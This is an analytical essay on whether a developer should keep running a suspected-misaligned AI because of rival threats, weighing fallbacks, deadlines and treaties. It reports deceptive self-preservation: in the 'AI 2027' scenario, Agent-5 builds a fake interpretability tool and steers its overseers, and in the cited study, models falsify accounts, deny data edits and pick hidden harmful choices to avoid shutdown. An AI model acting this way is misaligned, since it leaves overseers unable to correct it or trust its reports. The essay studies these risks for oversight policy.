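The people who assess a rival's threat often gain from keeping the suspect system running. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rival is close to a dangerous capability, and that a company profiting from its suspect system would warn about the rival 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the company's warning should raise the probability only to about 33%. The same warning should raise it to about 66% if it came from an adviser with nothing to gain, who would give it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 20% if it weren't.

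Outsiders may also be unable to check the claim. An intelligence agency can have good reasons to hide how it learned something, and a developer may not want to reveal what it knows about a competitor, but this secrecy also keeps outsiders from seeing when the evidence is weak. Other claims are public but too vague to test. If an official says that China is racing towards AGI without saying what it will build or by when, no later event can show that the official was wrong.

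Decision-makers may demand proof of misalignment while accepting the external threat on much weaker evidence. OpenBrain's executives call the case against Agent-4 inconclusive, but nobody in the account of the debate asks for similar proof that DeepCent would overtake them and then do something terrible. In the earlier example, shutting down was the better choice once the probability of misalignment passed about 32%. A committee that insisted on 90% certainty would keep running a system that was 60% likely to be misaligned, and would accept a total risk of about 39% instead of 30%.

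American officials have made a similar comparison without giving figures. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His claim is the fourth premise of the argument for deferral, applied to military AI in general. It may be true of some systems, but it can't be true of every system, however badly aligned.

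People can also argue for continuing whatever the facts are. In the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain's leaders first resist a pause because DeepCent is only two months behind. In the ending where they continue, DeepCent soon falls three months behind. China's leader fears both an American attempt at regime change and misaligned AI, and offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public favours negotiating. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and the race continues.

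A narrow lead over rivals can be used to argue that there is no time to stop a suspect system, and a wider lead to argue that there is no reason to. The second argument is weaker, because a longer lead does not remove the evidence against the system. If someone would continue whether the lead was two months, three months or twenty, the lead isn't their reason for continuing. Anyone whose decision really depends on the lead should be able to name a length at which they would pause.

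### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket built to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States, a prediction known as the *missile gap*. American intelligence agencies recorded their forecasts in National Intelligence Estimates, which the government has since declassified.

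| Date of the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | As many as 500 in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961, 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (Air Force) |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time |

The true number in 1961 was probably about four. The 1958 figure described what Soviet industry could produce if the government ordered it, and politicians who repeated such figures often left out that condition.

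The people who made the three estimates of Soviet missile numbers in August 1960 had access to much the same intelligence. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave an estimate four times as high as the Army and Navy's. But the Army and Navy had an interest in a low estimate, because they competed with the Air Force for money. Their estimate was the most accurate of the three, though still more than ten times too high.

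John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he didn't publish them. The planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so there might have been missiles elsewhere. New spy satellites photographed much more of the country, and by September 1961 most of the intelligence agencies had abandoned the high estimates, though the Air Force still dissented.

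Much of the early alarm about a missile gap was honest error. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his missiles, and analysts had little to check his boasts against. The later American buildup looks more like a case of pretext, because it no longer depended on a Soviet lead. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, and by the autumn the government had good evidence for this. It went on expanding its missile force anyway, eventually to 1,000 Minuteman missiles as well as other types.

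However, officials had other reasons for it, including fear of what the Soviet Union might build next. That fear proved justified, since by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

Correcting the missile estimates took three years and a new kind of satellite, even though the missiles were large and needed fixed launch sites. A committee deciding whether to shut down an AI system may have only weeks, and a rival's unreleased model leaves much less visible evidence.

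### Citing China to get something else

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of a real race to develop AI from the risks of talking about AI development as a race. Both could make conflict more likely or encourage people to neglect safety. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real events, such as China's announcement of ambitious national goals.

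Ó hÉigeartaigh was more sceptical in a 2025 manuscript, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article drawn from a forthcoming paper he co-wrote, quotes him describing the race for decisive strategic advantage as a "dangerous fiction". He argues that this fiction distorts reality and could also come true if enough people act on it.

The article collects cases in which companies cited China when they wanted something. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after a scandal over the misuse of users' data. He warned that restricting American work on areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models.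 The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it to support every proposal. One proposal was to loosen copyright restrictions on training data, which an AI company would want even if China had no AI industry. This suggests that the request didn't depend on the claim about China, though the claim could still be true.

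According to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman began telling American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* recounts that when officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." An official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch.

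*The New Yorker* also reported that OpenAI's executives had considered a plan to get money from several governments by making each afraid to be the one that didn't pay. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called it "basically, a prisoner's dilemma". PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* notes that the company dropped the idea after employees talked about quitting. It also quotes a more innocent description of the discussions, which says they were about how to encourage cooperation between nations.

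Companies also cite the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip sales to China so that the United States stays ahead. Transformer reports that Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Both companies may be sincere, but each favors the policy that suits its business.

A financial stake doesn't always mean that the threat is a pretext, though. After publishing his essay on the AI race, Leopold Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. It now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He profits if people believe him, but people who sincerely believe a forecast also tend to invest based on it.

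*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) attacks these arguments most directly. Abiri calls the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Giving up oversight is supposed to bring a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater national security, but he argues that it brings none of them. He says technical advantages disappear within months, clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and unregulated AI gives adversaries better tools for propaganda and biological weapons. He thinks the belief survives because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories.

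If Abiri is right that leads disappear within months, a developer that shuts down its system gives up little of lasting value, but its rival will also reach the same dangerous capability sooner. Explaining why people believe in the race doesn't show that they are wrong, so Abiri tests the three promises separately.

Arbel and Tokson write that a race can put real pressure on developers or give those who neglect safety "a convenient alibi". None of these cases involved a decision to keep a particular suspect system running. But a company that cites China to avoid a testing requirement would have a much stronger incentive to make the same argument if it were about to lose its best model.

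### Threat assessments from the suspect system

A developer that relies on a suspect system for research or network defence will probably also use it to study its rivals. Agent-4 monitors OpenBrain's network for intruders, so to find out whether Chinese hackers are getting in, the company has to rely on the system it is thinking of shutting down.

Its successor, Agent-5, goes much further in the ending by Kokotajlo and colleagues where OpenBrain continues. It works out what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop, ensures that none appears, and produces plenty that encourages trust. It builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The committee isn't especially hard to persuade. Its members have already decided that things are probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since.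 China is also only a few months behind.

Agent-5 later convinces the American military that China is using its AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises weapons that can resist them. The generals overcome their discomfort with removing people from decision-making. In Beijing, the Chinese AI systems make the same argument to their own side.

All this is fiction, but the arithmetic shows how a system could avoid shutdown without persuading anybody that it was safe. In the worked example, the risk from rivals after a shutdown was 30%. If the system helps prepare the threat assessment and raises that figure to 50%, the highest probability of misalignment at which continuing makes sense rises from about 32% to about 67%. A committee could then believe that the system was more likely than not to be misaligned and still vote to keep it running.

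An aligned system would probably give an honest estimate, but a misaligned one might not. The estimate is therefore least reliable if the system is misaligned, which is what the members are worried about. Trusting the estimate a little less doesn't solve that problem. They need an estimate from people or a different model, made without evidence from the suspect system.

### How models behave when they face replacement

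Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, tested whether existing models would deceive people to avoid being shut down. In their first experiment, a model managed a fictional company's accounts for five years. The researchers told it that the board would replace it after consecutive losses and that nobody would monitor its changes to the raw data. The company made money for two years, then lost money for three.

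All four models tested reported the two profits correctly. In the final year, three reported a false profit in four of five runs, and the fourth did so in two of five. They often altered the raw data as well. When the researchers asked about the changes, three of the four models denied making them.

The researchers then tested 20 models on 1,000 short scenarios that combined 20 fields of work, ten roles and five kinds of crisis. In each, the model could act ethically and probably be shut down, or protect itself by doing something harmful. It had to give one choice that users would see and a second that nobody would see, along with its "inner thoughts".

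| Model | Harmful choice shown to users | Harmful choice in hidden answer | Refused to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.9% | 43.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude-Opus-4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

One recorded answer closely resembles the argument for deferral. Llama-3.1-405B played EthiGuard, a system that monitors the ethics of military AI and has discovered a bias in itself. Reporting the bias would mean going offline for a complete rebuild. The model chose to report the bias in its public answer but to conceal it in its hidden one, partly because a rebuild would "leave a gap in ethical oversight during a crucial period". In another scenario, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose in its hidden answer to falsify a threat assessment and delete records of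 a problem with its own training data, an option the researchers had given it.

These percentages are poor estimates of how often a model would deceive a real committee. Asking for a hidden answer encourages the model to play a character with a secret. When Lu and colleagues asked for just one answer, the small model Llama-3.1-8B made harmful choices only 4% of the time, compared with 46% in its hidden answers. The scenarios also stressed that the harmful action would be hard to detect and left out its bad consequences. The researchers don't claim to have uncovered any model's real thoughts, and newer models may behave differently.

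In a later part of the study, the researchers added a reminder that completing the mission mattered most and that a model that had been shut down could no longer help anyone. Harmful choices rose from 8% to 46% in Qwen3-8B, another small model, but only from 4% to 10% and from 6% to 14% in the other two models tested. Still, a developer that keeps telling its system how badly the country needs it may be giving the system a reason to resist being shut down.

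### Interested parties on both sides

A threat can be real even when somebody benefits from it. In the earlier example, the company's warning barely raised the probability of danger above 30%, but it didn't lower that probability either. Dismissing the threat because the company benefits is also a mistake, since the original reasons for the 30% estimate remain.

Several critics of the race story accept that the concerns behind it have some basis. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls both the competition with China and the risks real, but questions whether either country can win a permanent advantage. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead has some value, but not enough to justify abandoning ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Transformer's article acknowledges that some advocates of the race sincerely believe in it and have legitimate concerns.

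People who warn about misalignment have interests too. Safety researchers gain money, attention and influence when others take the danger seriously. The publication Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation that is concerned with global catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic. A competitor might call for a shutdown because it wants the suspect system's customers.

Misalignment can also be a pretext. Someone who wants the system shut down to protect jobs or embarrass the government may cite test results, even though they would want the shutdown whatever the results were. In "AI 2027", Chinese and Russian propaganda bots help spread public anger after the leak about Agent-4, and both countries join calls for a pause. Agent-4 really is misaligned, even though their motives are suspect.

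### Tests for an outsider

An outsider can't rerun the decision without the threat, but can look for signs of what the decision depended on. Anyone giving a serious warning should name the rival, the capability and a date, and explain how keeping the system running would help. The missile-gap estimates specified a weapon, a number and a year, so people could eventually see that the estimates were wrong. Altman's reported claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project came with no source that anyone could check.

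It also matters who made the estimate, what they stood to gain and whether the suspect system contributed. If possible, somebody with the opposite interest should make a second estimate. The estimate of August 1960 was badly wrong, but it recorded each service's figures, so readers could see how far the services disagreed.

A decision-maker's other actions are often better evidence of its motives than its warnings about rivals. A developer that sincerely fears a hostile state should guard its model weights closely, and one that needs the system to stop cyberattacks should be willing to withdraw it from other work. If a developer says it is protecting hospitals but keeps using every copy of the system to train its next product, protecting hospitals probably isn't its main reason for deferring the shutdown.

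Another test is how a developer responds to offers of mutual restraint. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that racing may make sense if the other side is certain to race, but argues that such certainty is implausible and that cooperation and deterrence can change a rival's behavior. A developer that would stop if its rival stopped should therefore welcome a chance to agree on a mutual stop. OpenBrain's leaders fail this test when they reject China's offer because they are ahead. OpenAI's decision to pause alone in September 2026 is evidence that it was not using its rivals as an excuse at that time.

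A government can have an honest reason to refuse a rival's offer of a mutual pause. The side that is behind gains most from a pause, and it may intend to cheat. But a government that refuses because it fears cheating should be able to say which inspections would satisfy it. If it makes no counter-offer and names no conditions, it would probably have kept its system running whatever the rival did.

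## Choices between shutting down and carrying on

Deferral may not be the best choice even if the rival poses a real threat and the people who cite it are sincere. The argument's fifth premise is that no other available option is better. A committee that votes only on whether to leave the system on or switch it off never tests that premise. Each alternative changes system risk and rival risk, uses up some of the lead, and can fail in its own way. The best alternatives are risk-superior moves, which lower both risks.

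The baseline is the worked example, in which the system has a 34.5% chance of being misaligned and the total risk is 30.7% if it keeps running and 30% if the developer shuts it down. Suppose the 30% figure applies when the developer doesn't replace the system with another AI.

### Going back to an older model

Most developers still have the model that the suspect one replaced. Their staff have watched it do months of real work, and it is less capable, so it could do less damage if it were also misaligned.

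Suppose the older model gives half as much protection, lowering rival risk from 30% to 25%. The developer thinks it has a 5% chance of being misaligned, and that a misaligned model of that ability would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time. The total risk is then

0.05 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 25.6%.

This is more than four percentage points better than either full use or a shutdown with no replacement. Most of the advantage disappears if the two models share a flaw. If the older model were as likely to be misaligned as the suspect model, the total risk would be 29.1%, and it would be that low only because the older model is weaker and can do less harm.

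How quickly a developer loses its lead depends on how much its research slows down. If it works at half its rival's speed, a two-month lead lasts four months and a two-year lead lasts four years.

Switching back to an older model can also fail for practical reasons. Staff may have rebuilt their tools around the newer model. The suspect system may also have worked on the older model's software, so the developer should restore a copy stored before the suspect system started work.

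### Restricting the suspect system

The developer could instead keep the suspect system for a narrow defensive job, such as looking for intruders on a network, and take it off everything else. The most important restriction is to bar it from any work on its successor, including indirect help such as choosing the successor's training data or grading its safety tests. In "AI 2027", Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's purposes, and after that, switching off Agent-4 would no longer remove the danger.

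Suppose the restrictions cut the chance that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe from 30% to 10%, and that an aligned system working under them lowers the risk from rivals only to 24%. The total risk is then 28.5% if the restrictions work and 33.3% if they don't. The higher figure is worse than full use, because the developer has given up some protection against rivals without reducing the danger from a misaligned system. In this example, restricted use beats a shutdown only if the restrictions have at least a 69% chance of working.

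Some defensive jobs need wide powers, and a system that controls a whole network has more opportunity to do harm than one that suggests repairs for people to check. Exceptions to a shutdown also tend to accumulate, because every team that lost access to the system can describe its own work as vital to security.

With restricted use, a developer loses about as much of its lead as it would by going back to an older model, since the suspect system stops doing research in both cases. The developer can also combine the two by giving research to the older model and leaving the suspect system to guard the network. Keeping the suspect system running is then worth the extra risk only if it guards the network much better than the older model would.

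### Deferral with an end date

A committee may still want the system at full strength for a while, perhaps because an important test will finish in three weeks. It can agree to a deferral that ends on a fixed date. The system then shuts down unless the members vote to renew, whereas under an open-ended deferral it keeps running if they can't agree. The committee can also require a larger majority for renewal. If the committee in "AI 2027" had needed seven votes out of ten to continue, the 6–4 vote would have stopped Agent-4.

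Deadlines slip, though. If a committee has an 80% chance of extending each one-month deferral, the system will run for five months on average. At 2% a month, the risk over five months is 9.6%.

Setting conditions in advance makes it harder to keep extending a deferral. The conditions should specify which test results and which news about the rival would end it. A committee that defers because it thinks a rival is two months behind could agree to end the deferral if the gap turns out to be six months. To judge the gap, it needs sources that don't depend on the suspect system. The committee should also keep the deferral's end date and conditions from the system, because a misaligned system that knows them can behave well until the date has passed. This secrecy is difficult if the system reads the company's messages.

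The person who decides whether to shut a system down should not gain from keeping it running, but OpenAI's rules leave such decisions to its chief executive, who would gain. Lifland quotes a proposal by Amodei that governments should be able to block the internal use of a model, as well as its release, if it presents an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so young. He still prefers giving governments this power to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

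Governments have interests too. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Officials who think this way may be as reluctant to stop as the executives are. An independent outsider may lean towards shutdown, since the public would blame them for a catastrophe caused by a system they left on, but might never notice a lead they gave up. Appointing a committee of people with both biases, and requiring a large majority to renew the deferral, is probably safer than looking for one neutral person.

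### Getting evidence sooner

Deferral is most useful when good evidence will arrive soon, and two of Amodei's proposals could bring it earlier. One would require every frontier AI company to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. These evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company, judge whether its safety measures are adequate and check that the measures operate as the company describes. Lifland also supports this proposal.

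Embedded evaluators could see a worrying result before the company's next report, and could read material that the company would cut from the public version to keep it from competitors. Worried employees could also go to the evaluators instead of a newspaper.

Bringing in outside evaluators lets the company keep almost all of its lead over rivals, but it doesn't make a misaligned system less dangerous unless somebody acts on what the evaluators find. They may also come to share the outlook of the people they work beside. If a system can hide its aims from the company's best researchers, a few outsiders with the same tools may not find them either.

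Amodei also proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. The company could use that time to test the model before its researchers came to depend on it. If it found a warning sign, it would lose much less by switching the model off than it would a year later.

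Suppose that each month of testing catches 40% of the misaligned models still undetected. Testing for 14 days, the period Anthropic is trying as an experiment, would catch about 21% of them. Testing for 60 days would catch 64%, and 90 days would catch 78%. The real rate is unknown, and it could be close to zero for faults that appear only when a model does real research.

A developer two months ahead of its rival may feel unable to wait ninety days if its rival does not, although it can keep using its earlier models while it waits. Companies could avoid the rule by improving their models in small steps, none of which counts as "significantly greater". Lifland's forecasts of the delay assume that the rule covers every small improvement, so this loophole could remove much of the benefit.

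Lifland's group considers capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research more promising than Amodei's approach, which is to block models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. A cap could take effect without anyone having to prove that a particular model was dangerous. But for the same reason, it would slow research without taking a suspect system out of use.

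### Preparing for a shutdown

A developer can make a later shutdown much less disruptive by preparing before it suspects a problem. The simplest preparation is to switch the system off for a day, let an older model and human staff do its work, and see what goes wrong. Repeating this regularly would show whether the fallback still works after the developer changes its tools.

A good fallback also lowers the chance of misalignment at which the developer should stop. In the worked example, full use is better than a shutdown with no replacement as long as the chance of misalignment is below about 32%. If the alternative is the older model, with a total risk of 25.6%, that limit falls to about 18%. Two developers with the same evidence of misalignment could therefore both be right to make different decisions if only one had prepared a fallback.

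Depending less on any single system helps for the same reason. A company can keep some people in practice at important tasks and use a model trained differently to check the main model's work. Both measures cost money and slow work somewhat every month, and there is no emergency in most months, so companies under competitive pressure will be tempted to drop them.

Security against theft makes shutdown less risky because it protects the developer's lead over rivals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. MIRI's researchers expect that, on the current path, companies will fail to secure their systems against hostile states in time, and America's adversaries will steal advanced models. If they are right, a developer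 could shut down its suspect system while a rival ran a stolen copy. The developer would then have given up the system's protection against rivals without removing the danger the system posed.

Strong security has a drawback when countries try to deter each other by threatening sabotage. The same agenda points out that this deterrence works only if each side can see how far the other's projects have progressed and can interfere with them. A rival could not see how far a perfectly secure project had progressed, and might fear it more as a result.

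People will hesitate to use a switch that stops everything. If a developer can stop the copies doing research and leave the ones protecting a hospital network running, it can deal with the danger from the research without leaving the hospital unprotected. Separate switches are useful only if the developer knows which copies do which work and the copies it leaves running can't take over the work of the ones it stopped.

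### A global off switch

All these options leave the rival free to carry on. If the rival had to stop as well, the first premise of the argument for deferral would be false, because a shutdown would no longer give anyone an advantage.

MIRI's agenda proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to stop dangerous AI development and use throughout the world. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. Building the Off Switch would not commit anyone to using it, so MIRI's researchers hope that people who doubt that misaligned AI is a serious danger will also support it.

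The switch could have several levels, so that governments could stop only some activities, or stop for a few months instead of decades. The agenda describes three stages of a halt. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's control. A pause of months or years would then give them time to plan. A moratorium would follow, lasting years or longer, until researchers had good reason to believe that progress could resume safely. The emergency stage is the most relevant to a suspect system, because it includes the power to shut down individual systems quickly.

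### An agreement to halt dangerous research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI give a detailed plan for a long halt, which they presented at a conference in 2026. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that nearly every other state would eventually join.

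The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations.

Governments would check compliance by monitoring chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by studying supply records and electricity use, inspecting suspicious sites and listening to whistleblowers. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have physical access to the monitored chips to tell whether they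 were running existing models or training new ones.

If an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two weeks for a run of 10²² operations and about four years for one of 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore easily break the lower limit but would have difficulty reaching the upper one. If a better algorithm needed only a tenth of the computing power, the four-year run would take about five months. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

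The agreement would let people keep using safe existing AI, and its training limits would not switch off a suspect system a developer had already built. The research ban would stop the system from helping to build a successor. The developer would also lose its main excuse for keeping the system on, because rivals could no longer train something better while it was off.

### Cheating, time and political will

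One objection is that a country could cheat. The calculation above suggests that cheating on a useful scale would take a large secret site, or many small ones working together, and either would give inspectors something to find. A government that hid thousands of chips before the agreement began would be a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues propose several independent ways of finding chips, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. They would also let the United States and China verify compliance themselves. These measures would make cheating harder but not impossible, and nobody knows whether they would be enough, because nobody knows how much a small hidden project could achieve.

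Time is also a problem, because a committee deciding about a suspect system may have weeks, while governments would probably need much longer to negotiate an agreement and count the world's chips. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders should have the text and the first steps ready before a crisis, and that waiting makes verification harder because chips spread and algorithms improve. This is a good reason to begin early, but it doesn't help a committee that already has a suspect system and no agreement.

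Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, that it would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that industry and investors would lose money. They think a 10% chance of extinction would justify these losses and risks. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% might well disagree.

Some critics fear that the power to halt AI everywhere would become a tool of tyranny. MIRI's agenda argues that a treaty with the same duties for every member is less dangerous than one country winning control of AI and imposing a halt on the rest. It rates the risk of lasting bad government as medium under an off switch and high under an American project to win the race. These ratings are the judgements of researchers who already favoured a halt.

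### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project would pause without waiting for a signed agreement. Lifland would then negotiate, and would slowly resume development only if the talks failed. While resuming, he would also look for ways to slow China down. He names Scher and colleagues' agreement and a deal from the project's own plan as models.

That plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, it calls for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries develop AI slowly and in view of one another. They would reveal everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their work.

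Pausing first makes a country's offer of a deal more credible, but it uses up the lead that protects the country if the talks fail. If a country eight months ahead stops all its research and the talks collapse after six months, it restarts only two months ahead. The rival could also prolong the talks deliberately. The country could limit this loss by announcing that the pause will end on a set date unless both sides have agreed on inspections. A country that began only two months ahead would have very little time to negotiate.

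The same order suits a single suspect system, and the developer gives up less. It can stop that system, then have its government invite the rival to take a matching step, while continuing its other work with an older model. Even if the rival refuses, the developer has had time to investigate.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the 2040 plan, knows that politicians may ignore it, but he told Axios that it was "still good to recommend what would actually be good". Plans that seem hopeless now may become useful after a frightening accident, though the first serious accident caused by a misaligned system might leave nobody able to use them.

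### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments took some small steps that September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. They created a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), an announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the same account.

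ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

The next US-China talks on AI were due in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides planned to share testing methods and create a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

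Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi told Trump on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and always keep AI under human control. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne reports that Bessent nevertheless announced the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. That week, the United States also tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

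None of these steps obliges either country to shut anything down or admit inspectors, so they offer little help to a developer that fears losing a race. Shared testing methods might help indirectly, because two sides that test for the same faults are less likely to disagree about how dangerous their systems are. Such disagreement can keep both racing.

The incident channel could be most useful during an attack. Participants in RAND's exercises needed to know whether China or a runaway AI system had attacked them, and a quick message from Beijing might have helped if they believed it. A government may be slower to use the channel to report a suspect system of its own, because a rival would also learn that the developer had just lost its best model.

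### Ranking the options

The table ranks the options a developer has on its own when it thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that its suspicion is right and it has an older model that it trusts more than the suspect one. Lower numbers are better. The ranks are judgements, and some would change if the facts were different.

When the rival is two months behind, the protection the suspect system provides is most valuable, and a short deferral can be better than a shutdown with no replacement. This holds only if the system can't fool the tests used to check it. If it can, shutdown should be preferred to deferral, even with no replacement.

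When the rival is two years behind, the system protects the developer much less. Suppose rival risk is 12% after a shutdown and 10% with an aligned system running. For full use to be better than even a shutdown with no replacement, the chance of misalignment must be below about 7%. If the older model may share the suspect system's flaw, the developer should consider using neither, since there is time to train another.

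Switching to an untested fallback during an attack could let the attacker in. The suspect system should therefore stay in its defensive role for a few days, unless it may be helping the attacker.

A developer cannot choose a joint pause alone, so the last row gives advice in place of a rank.

| Option | Rival two months behind | Rival two years behind | Attack in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older model takes over | 1 | 1 | 2, or 1 if staff have rehearsed the change |
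| The suspect system does only narrow defensive work, until a fixed date | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The suspect system does all its work, until a fixed date | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Shutdown with no replacement | 4 | 2 | 4, or 1 if the system may be helping the attacker |
| The suspect system does all its work, with no end date | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Joint pause with the rival | Propose it at once, but act without waiting for an answer | Negotiate while the system is off | Too slow to help, but use the incident channel to find out who is attacking |
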